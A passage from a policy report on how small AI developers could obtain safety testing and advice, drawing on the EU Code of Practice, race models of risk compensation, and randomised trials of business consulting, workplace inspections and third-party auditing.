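| Supporting and monitoring it | An executive who does not also run research or products | At least one executive, with no such separation mentioned |
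| Checking that it works | A designated person with an internal audit team | The board reviews it periodically |
| Reporting on the model to the AI Office | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity require |
| Outside testing and monitoring after release | The company arranges it | The same duty, but the AI Office may help |

These concessions mostly reduce paperwork and the number of management posts. They do not shorten the tests or lower the standard of evidence, which seems right, since a model is no less dangerous because its developer is small. The concession in the second row is more worrying because it lets one executive both run the product and monitor its risks. A company too small to separate these roles has a greater need for an outsider who can see its test results.

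The offer of help is also weak. Smaller signatories "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources", so the office can decline. It is short of staff, and the chapter's drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. The arrangement also has almost no track record. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement could begin only in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

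A provision open to companies of any size could save small developers more work. A company can skip outside testing for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on sale before the code appeared. The newer model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no real risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The company also needs enough information to assess the reference model fully, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces), which is almost impossible to get for another company's closed model. If a leading developer openly released an older model with its test results and a description of its safeguards, smaller companies could use it as their reference. The signatories recognise the advantages of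 sharing test methods and infrastructure, but the code does not oblige them to share either.

### When cheaper safety raises total risk

The main objection to sharing safety knowledge is that developers may respond to better protection by taking bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation. An AI company with a better filter may release a model it would otherwise have held back, much as a driver with a seatbelt may drive a little faster.

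Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in a preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, worked out when this could make everyone less safe. In their model, two states race to use a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. A state can wait, or it can launch a version of the technology at any power level up to its knowledge level. Launching at its full knowledge level causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Launching one level lower has a smaller probability of disaster, δ₁, but is less likely to win the race. A state at level 3 can launch with no risk. Winning has a payoff of 0, losing has a payoff of −*e*, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Enmity, *e*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each state minds the other's victory.

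Safety research lowers δ₀. If the states keep behaving as before, this makes a disaster less likely, but it also makes a full-power launch more tempting. The draft's example of low enmity sets *e* at 0.3, δ₁ at 5% and the chance of learning at 25% a round, and starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. Solving the model with these values gives the following results. (Where several outcomes are stable, the table shows the safest.)

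| Risk of a full-power launch (δ₀) | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both launch below full power | 4% |
| 19% | The leader launches below full power and the laggard waits. If it catches up, both launch at full power | 10% |
| 16% | Both launch at full power immediately | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

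Reducing the risk of a full-power launch from 22% to 16% makes a disaster four times as likely, because both states stop waiting. Further reductions lower the chance of disaster, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

In this model, safety knowledge makes disaster more likely when competitors are holding back and the improvement is large enough to tempt them to stop doing so, but too small to offset the risk this adds. This happens more easily when enmity is low, because friendlier rivals are more willing to wait. Bitter rivals may already be launching at full power, in which case a safer technology means fewer disasters. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with more than two competitors, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. They suggest that researchers should sometimes keep a partial safety advance to themselves until it is good enough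 to reduce the danger substantially.

Shared knowledge can also help a laggard catch up, which affects risk differently. Under some further conditions, the effect depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the least powerful version ends the race. If this product is at most 2δ₁, neither state launches until it can do so safely. In a middle range, a laggard waits while it is behind but launches once it catches up, so helping it raises the risk. Above a higher threshold, the laggard gambles out of desperation while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. This effect could matter for AI because an engineer who learns to bring out a model's hidden abilities for a safety test may also learn how to improve the model.

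More recent theory supports part of the objection. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a common danger can race forever if the risk is low but will not race if it is high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether it improves safety or performance faster. A donor that gives a developer free computing time for testing should therefore check that the time is not used for training.

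Some of the same researchers have given one of the best replies, using a related model that applies to competing companies (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*). *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance. But it calls an actual increase in total risk an edge case, "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it needs two restrictive assumptions, that the safety advance works at every level of performance and that a particular formula decides who wins. The two models probably disagree partly because the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* have only a few power levels, so a small change can lead them to a much riskier launch.

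In the companion model, safety advances also help most when companies care little about safety. Such a company already releases the most powerful model it can build, so it cannot easily turn extra safety into extra performance. This is reassuring about many smaller developers. A company that releases its models with hardly any testing is not holding back much, so a better filter is unlikely to make it more reckless. The objection is more serious for a cautious developer that has kept a dangerous model unreleased because it lacks adequate safeguards.

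Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, players moved forward 1 step if they chose safe development and 1.5 steps if they chose unsafe development, but unsafe choices added to their own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%, whereas risk compensation would predict fewer unsafe choices at 90%. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by over 80% in the fullest analysis, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

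This weakens the objection a little. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the participants were not running companies, and the findings about opponents and falling behind came from analyses the researchers had not planned. Risk may also matter more at levels below 60%, where the thresholds in *Safety Not Guaranteed* lie. If the pattern holds for companies, a smaller developer will pay more attention to what its rivals release than to a modest change in its own risk.

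On balance, the objection is a reason to choose carefully what to share with smaller developers, but a poor reason to share nothing. Tests are safer to share than safeguards because a test measures danger without reducing it, so it gives an honest developer no new reason to release a riskier model unless it is badly run and gives false comfort. Among safeguards, a complete and proven one is better to share than a partial one. The provider can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that rivals can sometimes reduce risk through a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. A more modest bargain would be enough for a small AI company, which could receive a leading laboratory's safeguards if it agreed in advance which test results would stop a release.

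### Tests that nobody can publish in full

Some test material would be useful to attackers, such as a collection of working jailbreaks, or the questions and correct answers in a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private for its leaderboard. Publishing a test can also make it unreliable, because its questions end up in the data used to train new models, whose scores then no longer reflect their real abilities.

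Publishers of tests for dangerous skills usually share the method and restrict the contents. They can explain what a test measures, how they score it and what result should cause concern, and add a few harmless examples. The EU code also accepts proxy tests, which stand in for classified material. A developer can run these itself, but it has to trust that a high score on the proxy indicates the dangerous skill.

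A provider can set security conditions for access to the full material or run the test on the developer's behalf. Security conditions tend to exclude the smallest companies, which are the least likely to have a secure network or staff who can handle such information. Testing on their behalf avoids this problem but teaches them less, because they receive a score without seeing how the testers reached it. The provider can partly make up for this by discussing the failures with the company's engineers in general terms. For example, telling them that the filter missed requests split across several messages would let them fix the weakness without seeing the requests.

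## Training, consulting and bought-in specialists at small firms

A company that lets outsiders test its model gets the model tested but learns less than if it ran the tests itself. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on how much small firms learn from attempts to teach them. A firm that lacks a skill can train its staff, bring in a consultant, hire a specialist, or pay another company to do the work. No experiment seems to have compared these options for AI safety. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared all four for marketing and accounting by randomly assigning firms in Nigeria to them.

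### Four kinds of help in Nigeria

The 753 firms had 2 to 15 workers each, operated in Lagos or Abuja, and had applied to a government programme for businesses that wanted to grow. Nearly all the owners had some higher education, and their profits averaged about $1,000 a month. Each kind of support went to about 150 firms, and a control group of similar size received nothing. The World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he’ll catch something*, McKenzie's own summary, gives the costs and the results after two years:

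| Support | What the firm received | Cost per firm | Business practices | Sales, profits and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours online and 12 days in a classroom | $2,000 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice over 6 to 9 months | $4,000 | Better | Higher |
| Hiring a specialist | Help with recruitment and a wage subsidy that shrank over 8 months | $2,000 | Better | Unclear |
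| Outside provider | A specialist for about one day a week, with a subsidy that shrank over 9 months | $2,000 | Better | Higher |

A course can teach owners which answers an interviewer hopes to hear, so the researchers verified 21 of the 41 practices themselves, using photographs, inspection and the firms' web pages. Scorers who did not know which support a firm had received also rated the quality of its digital marketing. Anyone evaluating a safety course for AI developers should do something similar, because an engineer who has just taken the course will be able to describe a good testing process whether or not the company has one.

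Most firms that could choose a specialist chose one in marketing, and the gains were in marketing. VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) reports that the share of marketing and digital marketing practices in use rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. Consulting helped relatively more with accounting and finance, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. In the second year's survey, using an outside provider raised profits by $98 a month. At that rate, a firm would earn back the $1,315 in subsidies in just over 13 months and the programme's full cost in about 20.

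Anderson and McKenzie planned to include 2,000 firms in the experiment, but delays in the programme stopped them from adding more after the initial batch. With the smaller sample, they could not tell whether hiring a specialist worked as well as using an outside provider or had no effect on the business. The evidence on consulting is also somewhat uncertain. In his summaries, McKenzie calls its effects on sales, profits and jobs statistically significant, while a later review that he helped edit describes them as positive but imprecise.

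*Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) pools many experiments, mostly with very small businesses, and finds that ordinary business courses raise profits by 10.7% and sales by 4.7% on average. One widely used course costs about $177 per person. The $98 gain from outside providers in Nigeria is about a tenth of the firms' starting profits, so it is proportionally no larger than the average gain from courses. The Nigerian course may also have had the usual small effect on business practices, since a rise of 5 percentage points was within the experiment's margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that a $2,000 course was worse value than $2,000 of a specialist's time, but it does not show that courses are useless.

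### Why doing the work beat teaching it

The newly hired specialists changed more in the firms than the trainers did because they did the work themselves. The trainers had more than 15 years of work experience on average, while the specialists were about 29 years old and had three and a half, so a lack of skill among the trainers does not explain the result. Owners of small firms have little time, and a course adds to the list of things they know they should be doing. In the model that multiplies knowledge, staff, authority and motive, training raises only knowledge, while a specialist also adds staff.

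Consulting fits this explanation less well, because the consultants mostly told owners how to do things and the owners still changed what they did. But the course covered general modules and then ended, whereas the consultants first looked at what each firm needed and then came back at least once a month. An owner who had promised to start keeping an income statement would have to explain at the next visit if it was still missing.

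The experiment measured success by whether a firm used a practice, not by whether anyone at the firm had learned it. A firm that cannot market itself without a hired marketer has gained capacity only if it keeps employing one. After the subsidies ended, firms retained at least a third of their specialists and were more likely than before to buy further services with their own money. The better practices also lasted for more than a year.

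Some of that persistence probably comes from the nature of marketing, since a website stays online after the person who built it leaves. But safety test results for one model provide little evidence about the next, more capable one. If an AI company uses a subsidy to buy a round of tests and then stops testing, its safety practice could be back where it started within months.

### What lasted in India and Colombia

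Two other experiments followed firms long enough to see what remained of a consultant's work. In *Does Management Matter*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai. The 17 firms were large, averaging about 270 employees. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, including those in the control group, and gave each a list of recommendations. They then spent four more months at the treatment plants, helping managers adopt up to 38 standard practices.

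At the start, the consultants found gaps like those in a thin safety framework. Of the plants in the treatment group, 93% recorded quality defects, but 29% checked the records daily, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them.

The treatment plants adopted an extra 38% of the practices within about a year, compared with 12% for the plants that got only a diagnosis and a list. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. *Do Management Interventions Last* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) estimates that profits rose by about $325,000 a year per plant, although McKenzie and colleagues' review gives the same figure per firm. On either basis, the gain would cover the consultants' full market price, up to $250,000 per firm, in less than a year.

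When the researchers went back in 2017, both groups were using fewer of the practices than just after the experiment. Treatment plants had gone from 25% of the practices before the experiment to 60% afterwards, and were now at 46%. Control plants had gone from 28% to 40%, and were now at 32%. Over eight years, plants that had help with implementation lost about 40% of their gain, and plants that had only received recommendations lost two thirds of a much smaller gain. Output per worker, which the researchers had to estimate from limited data, was still 35% higher in the treated firms.

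Plants were more likely to drop a practice after the plant manager changed, when the directors were busier, and when few other firms used it. These conditions will all be common at a small AI developer, where people change jobs often, the founders are busy, and few other firms have routines to imitate. The practices spread widely between plants of the same firm but very little between firms. A donor that pays for one developer's safety procedures should therefore not expect other developers to adopt them.

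Few small firms could afford consulting on this scale. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) tested a cheaper local version in Colombia, and a still cheaper one in which firms shared the consultants. The study divided 159 car-parts makers, with 59 employees on average, equally among individual consulting, group consulting and a control group. Again, every firm first received a diagnosis.

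In the group version, three to eight firms from the same area met the consultants together, usually in a conference room. Each firm sent whoever was responsible for the day's topic, such as finance or production. Because the consultants saw less of the factories, they asked each firm to bring photographs of the changes it had made. A consultant also visited each firm once a month.

| Programme | Cost per firm | Gain in practices over the control group | Business results |
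|---|---|---|---|
| India, individual | $75,000 at a discount, up to $250,000 at market price | About 26 points | Productivity up 17% in the first year |
| Colombia, individual | $28,950 | 8 to 10 points | Smaller gains, too uncertain to tell from zero |
| Colombia, group | $10,500 | 8 to 10 points | Sales up 28% to 33% within three years or so |

At the middle of the range, each extra point of good practice in Colombia cost about $3,200 with individual consulting and $1,200 with groups. The group figure leaves out some travel and managers' time, worth perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 per firm, but including them does not change the conclusion. The Indian study used a different list of practices, so a point there is not quite equivalent.

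Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026), in *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, found that the advantage lasted, with sales in the group-consulting firms about 55% higher than in the control group, counting closed firms as having no sales. These firms were also 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to have survived, though this result is of borderline statistical significance. The difference was largest among firms that had been badly managed at the start, of which 92% survived with group consulting and 56% without any consulting. The estimated effects of individual consulting on sales and profits were about half as large as those of group consulting, but they were not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the group-consulting effects. Group consulting was much cheaper than individual consulting and apparently no worse, but it is less safe to conclude that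 it was better.

Because of a funding delay, the groups started more than a year after the individual consulting. Only 68% of the firms assigned to a group finished the programme, compared with 87% of those assigned to individual consulting. The comparison includes the firms that dropped out, so the groups probably look less effective than they were for the firms that stayed.

It is not entirely clear why groups did so well. Working on the same problem at the same time seems to have helped, since firms tended to improve the practices that other members of their group were also improving. Having a member that was already excellent at something made no difference. McKenzie and colleagues describe a similar comparison in Peru, involving 1,098 businesses owned by women, with three workers on average. Individual and group consulting both raised sales and profits substantially, but group consulting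 cost $686 per business, compared with $1,285 for individual consulting.

### Changed behaviour and fewer injuries

None of these firms was trying to become safer. The evidence on safety comes from dangerous jobs, where researchers have studied training courses much more than consulting or outsourcing.

Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*, combined 95 studies covering nearly 21,000 workers. They sorted the courses by how actively trainees took part, from lectures, videos and pamphlets at the low end to practising the real task after watching it done properly at the high end. The most engaging courses were about three times as effective as the least engaging at teaching knowledge and skills, and more engaging courses were also associated with fewer accidents and injuries. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different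 studies in different workplaces, so the employers that paid for hands-on training may also have been more careful in other ways.

A stricter review, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012), included only randomised trials and found 22. The trials gave strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but not enough evidence that it reduces injuries or illness.

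This gap may mean that the new behaviour did not matter much, or that the trials were too small to detect the benefit. If a course cut the share of workers injured each year from 4% to 3%, a trial would need about 5,300 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few training trials are close to that size. There are far fewer than 5,300 small AI developers, so no trial will show directly that training them prevents catastrophes.

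### When the Nigerian ranking would carry over

Business results differ from safety results mainly in who benefits. A marketer who brings in customers helps to pay her own wages, whereas a tester who finds that a model can help to attack a power grid may make the company miss its launch date. Even though marketing help appears to have been profitable in Nigeria, firms kept only about a third of their specialists. A developer that pays for testing while the public receives most of the benefit has less reason to continue it, unless a regulator or customer insists.

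The ranking also holds only if the task can be separated from the rest of the firm's work. An outside marketer can do useful work in one day a week without knowing how the owner runs the workshop, and an outside specialist can similarly run a standard test of a model's hacking ability. Deciding whether the result is acceptable requires more knowledge of the firm, because the decision depends on who will use the model, what safeguards it has and what else the firm knows about it.

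Small firms also struggle to judge the quality of the help they buy. McKenzie and colleagues point out that profits vary so much that a firm can hardly tell whether advice has helped it. Safety tests are even harder to judge, because a careless tester who misses a dangerous ability reports the same result as a careful one who correctly finds nothing. The Nigerian programme screened its providers beforehand. Without such screening, a small developer could easily buy the cheapest test and learn nothing. Testers also have some reason to please a developer that chooses and pays them.

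Finally, small firms have to be able to find and afford the specialists. Lagos has plenty of accountants, but experienced AI model evaluators are scarce everywhere.

The ranking seems likely to hold for well-defined technical tasks at companies that already want an honest answer. After a course, busy engineers there would probably intend to do the work but not get to it, while an outside tester would produce a result within weeks. The Nigerian experiment offers little guidance on tasks that depend on the company's own authority, because it didn't test outsourcing the owner's decisions.

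### A developer with 40 employees

Consider an invented company with 40 employees and no safety team, which releases two new models a year and runs them on its own servers. Some of its safety management can go to outsiders:

| Task | What an outsider can do | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Run them on each new model and explain the results | Supply a version with few safeguards and answer questions about it |
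| Security review | Look for weaknesses and attempt a break-in | Fix the faults and control who has access every day |
| Safeguards | Supply filters and attack them | Decide what to block and watch how people use the model |
| Release decision | Give an opinion | Set limits in advance and delay the release if a result exceeds them |
| Incident response | Help to investigate afterwards | Notice the problem, then restrict or withdraw the model |

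Dangerous-capability testing is the clearest case for hiring outside specialists, because it needs rare skills for only a few weeks at a time. Whether this is also cheaper depends on how often the company releases a model. If outside testing costs *p* per model, and in-house testing costs *F* per year plus *c* per model, in-house testing is cheaper once the company releases more than *F*/(*p* − *c*) models per year.

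Suppose outside testing costs $60,000 per model, while a specialist costs $200,000 a year and in-house tests need $10,000 of computing per model. (These prices are made up.) The two options cost the same at four models a year. A company testing two models a year would pay $120,000 for outside testing or $220,000 to do the work itself. This comparison counts only the specialist's testing, so it undervalues someone who can also read outside reports, supervise fixes and take charge in an incident.

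A small developer would have trouble hiring such a person. Leading laboratories compete for experienced testers, so the company would probably end up with someone junior, as the Nigerian firms did. A junior marketer can learn from mistakes without doing much harm, but a junior tester working alone may report that a dangerous model is safe, with no colleague to catch the error. It seems better to start with outside testers and have one of the company's engineers work beside them. After two or three models, that engineer may be able to run the simpler tests while the outsiders do the hard ones and check the rest.

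Security review resembles the Indian experiment more than the Nigerian one. Reviewers can find in a week that half the staff have access to the model's parameters, but the parameters are no safer until somebody restricts that access and keeps it restricted as people join and leave. The Indian plants that received only a diagnosis adopted few of the recommendations and later dropped most of those. A company that can afford ten days of security consulting should therefore have the consultants spend only some of those days finding faults and the rest working with its staff to fix them.

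The company cannot buy release decisions in the same way. It could sign a contract that lets an outside expert veto a launch, and for a company this small that might be wise. An adviser can write the terms in a day, but the founders would still have to agree to them, choose the limits and obey the veto when a customer is waiting.

Incident response has to stay inside the company mainly because of time. If users discover on a Saturday night that the model will write working malware, someone has to switch off a feature or bring back the previous version within hours, before an outside investigator would even have access to the systems. Because staff must do this work themselves, training is the right support, and Burke and colleagues' findings suggest that it should be hands-on. A slideshow about incident procedures would probably do little. Staff would learn more from an afternoon exercise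 in which a trainer plants a fake incident and they have to find it, decide who is in charge, restrict the model and draft the report to the regulator.

Group consulting could make much of this affordable. Five or six small developers might share an evaluator who meets them every month. Each company would bring its latest test results, as the Colombian firms brought photographs, making it harder to claim progress that had not happened. The companies should not be direct rivals. In a Chinese experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, members of business groups passed on information about a grant only when they did not compete with each other. A maker of coding models, a speech company and a protein-design lab would have less to hide from one another than three chatbot makers, though their risks would also have less in common.

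### Who could do the testing

Few organisations are well qualified to test models for severe risks. METR examines what models can do without supervision, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help make biological weapons, and the company Irregular focuses on hacking. They work mostly with the leading developers, whose models are the most capable and reach the most people. A company of 40 people with two releases a year would be a minor client for any of them. Government institutes sometimes test smaller companies' models. Those in Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3, but too late to influence its release.

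Britain has a much larger market in AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems work as they should. The government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms worked in it, 84 of them specialists. Most of their customers probably want to know whether a recruitment tool is biased or a chatbot leaks personal data. These services are useful, but a firm that provides them may not be able to tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

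In September 2025 the government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of testing and checking AI systems. The roadmap identified uneven quality, a skills shortage and poor access to information about models as obstacles for the assurance industry, and proposed work on professional standards. These measures should improve the supply of outside evaluators, and better methods would eventually help small developers too.

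The Nigerian research suggests that improving supply will not be enough. In a follow-up experiment, firms received information about local service providers, including quality ratings based on visits by mystery shoppers. The ratings affected which providers firms preferred, but ratings alone did not lead more firms to buy. More firms bought when they received subsidies, and some continued buying afterwards. The British fund pays to develop new methods, so a small developer that doubts whether it needs testing will still have to pay full price for it.

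A voucher for outside testing would address this more directly. At an assumed £40,000 per test, £11 million would pay for 275 tests. But there are so few qualified testers that issuing many vouchers at once might mostly raise prices or attract less competent testers. A modest scheme could start with a short list of approved testers and reduce its contribution over time, as the Nigerian programme did. It might pay the whole cost for a developer's first model, half for the second and nothing after the third. If developers dropped out as soon as they had to pay, that would show that lack of knowledge was not their only obstacle.

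## How inspections, customers and auditors change what advice achieves

The Indian textile plants followed their consultants' advice without an inspector because better management raised their profits. A small AI developer gains much less from safety work, so it may act on advice only if an inspector, a customer or an auditor pressures it to. Regulators have argued for decades about whether such pressure makes advice more effective or undermines it.

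### Ignorance, cost and trust

Many firms break rules by mistake. *Do 'Carrots' Work?* (Stafford, 2011) gives the example of New Hampshire, where fewer than half of the businesses producing hazardous waste met the training rules. State officials blamed a common belief that general workplace-safety training was enough. Supporters of a cooperative approach also argue that a firm will tell a trusted adviser about problems it would hide from someone who can fine it. *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fear that inflexible punishment makes well-meaning firms hostile and less willing to comply.

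The opposing view is that safety is a cost, and that a firm complies when the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine) exceeds the cost of complying. Advice reduces only the cost of finding out what to do. A developer can learn from a free guide how to test a model's hacking ability, but still has to bear the cost of delaying the launch by a month. Advice without enforcement may even discourage honest firms, which see their competitors break the rules without penalty.

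In a compromise that John Scholz modelled in 1984, the regulator cooperates with a firm as long as the firm cooperates, and punishes the firm if it takes advantage. If this model describes firms well, advice should work better where penalties are more likely, but if ignorance is the main problem, advice should work without any threat.

### Random inspections

California's workplace inspectors chose firms at random from a list of employers in high-risk industries, so researchers could measure the effect of an inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not. Most were small or medium-sized, with 34 employees on average, according to *The effectiveness of targeted labour inspections in occupational health and safety*, a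 briefing on this and two other studies by Canada's Institute for Work & Health.

Over the following four years, injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms. At the injury rates in these industries, that is about one fewer injury every three years at a firm of average size. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that injury compensation also cost 26% less. The researchers detected no harm to sales, jobs or the firms' survival.

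The same team later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces and found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work, or 4% fewer among those that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries, a cost of roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years.

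Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, pooled studies of many designs and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with a margin of error from 3% to 43%. The pooled estimate is probably too high, because the two lotteries gave much lower figures.

Inspectors also give advice when they point out hazards. The lotteries therefore compare getting both advice and pressure with getting neither. To find out what advice does on its own, researchers have to study visits that carry no threat of a fine.

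### Visits that firms ask for

Washington State's inspectors visit about 7,000 workplaces a year, and its consultants make another 2,500 visits at employers' request. The consultants issue no citations (formal notices of a violation), but the employer must correct any violation they find, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Injury Claims After Inspection* (2018).

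Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, matched ten years of visits with injury claims. At fixed sites such as factories and shops, claims fell 4.3% more after an inspection than at firms without one. Where inspectors issued a citation, claims fell about 20%, excluding strains and similar complaints. This suggests that penalties matter, although cited firms presumably had more hazards to fix.

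The researchers wrote only that similar results "may also exist" for consultations. The department's *Effectiveness of compliance activities* cites the same study as strong evidence for both kinds of visit. The researchers' caution seems right, because firms choose whether to ask for a consultation. Suppose that ten firms out of a hundred appoint new safety managers, who cut injuries by a fifth and also request a free consultation in their first month. Compared with the other ninety firms, these ten would appear to have improved because of the consultations, even if the consultations had no effect. Firms may also ask for help after an unusually bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. The bias can also make consultations look less effective than they are, if firms that start to care about safety also start to record more of their injuries.

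Ontario assigned safety consultations and inspections to firms at random, so that their effects could be compared with those of no visit. Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health*, studied 2,153 manufacturers with poor injury records. The province offered 600 of them a consultation, selected 619 for inspection and gave 934 neither. Over the next 21 months, claims fell by 10% to 12% in all three groups. Without the untreated group, the decline could have been mistaken for an effect of the consultations and inspections.

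This result is stronger evidence against short consultations than against consulting in general. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, reports an average contact time of three hours, compared with 88 hours of consulting in the Nigerian experiment. The comparison was also blurred because inspectors visited 22% of the untreated firms and never reached 22% of the firms they were supposed to inspect. Ontario carried out 15 inspections per 1,000 workers, against 0.5 in California, so one more visit may have made little difference to firms that already expected inspectors.

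A Norwegian trial is even less conclusive. In *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned home-care services in 96 municipalities to an inspection, a workshop with inspectors or neither. The inspections and the workshops each had no significant effect on employees' health or sick leave. But only 42% of employees answered the first survey, two thirds of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began partway through the trial.

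### Letters and visits from an environmental regulator

An experiment with letters separated the effects of information and threats more clearly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires building contractors who may disturb old lead paint to hold a safety certificate. They apply online and confirm that their workers have the right training. Many are sole traders or small firms, and few had applied. The EPA sent four different letters to 20,000 Californian contractors and no letter to a further 5,000. Short and colleagues counted how many had a certificate four months later.

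| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Information only | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Information and a warning about inspections | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Information and a moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Information and a business opportunity | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

Most of the increase came from the basic information. The warning added to it only among contractors who had never held a certificate, and it did not discourage the others. But even the basic letter came from an enforcement agency and mentioned penalties, so it also put some pressure on contractors. The EPA was inspecting fewer than 0.5% of renovators a year, and the warning may become less effective once contractors notice how rare inspections are.

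The experiment measured whether contractors completed a form, which is much easier than changing how they work. Even so, over 95% of those who got the most effective letter did not complete the form. A letter might persuade small AI developers to register with a regulator or name a safety contact, but it would be much less likely to make them delay a release.

Stafford studied more demanding rules, using data on nearly 350,000 producers of hazardous waste. In regions where the EPA made more advisory visits, producers of small quantities of waste broke the rules less often the following year, but large producers did not. The result for small producers is statistically weak, and the effect seems too large to come from the visits themselves. Two extra visits per 1,000 facilities were associated with a drop in the typical facility's chance of a violation from about 8% to 7.3%, which would mean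 seven fewer violators for every two visits. The number of visits probably reflects other things that active regional offices did, such as running workshops, or differences between the regions.

Her results give little support to the compromise view. Where penalties were higher, advisory visits seemed to work better for the smallest producers but worse for the largest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

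Many regulators rely on private auditors to tell them which firms break the rules. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

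Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 small and medium-sized plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new arrangement:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees whatever the result |
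| Repeat checks | None | Engineering colleges measured 20% of readings again, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the repeat checks |

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The usual fee often didn't cover the cost of sampling, so some auditors had probably not measured anything.

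The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Each change removed a different reason for auditors to lie. Random assignment prevented a plant from replacing an honest auditor with a lenient one. Payment from the pool covered the cost of the work and did not depend on whether the plant was satisfied. Repeat checks made it risky to take the higher fee and invent the numbers, or to accept a bribe. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

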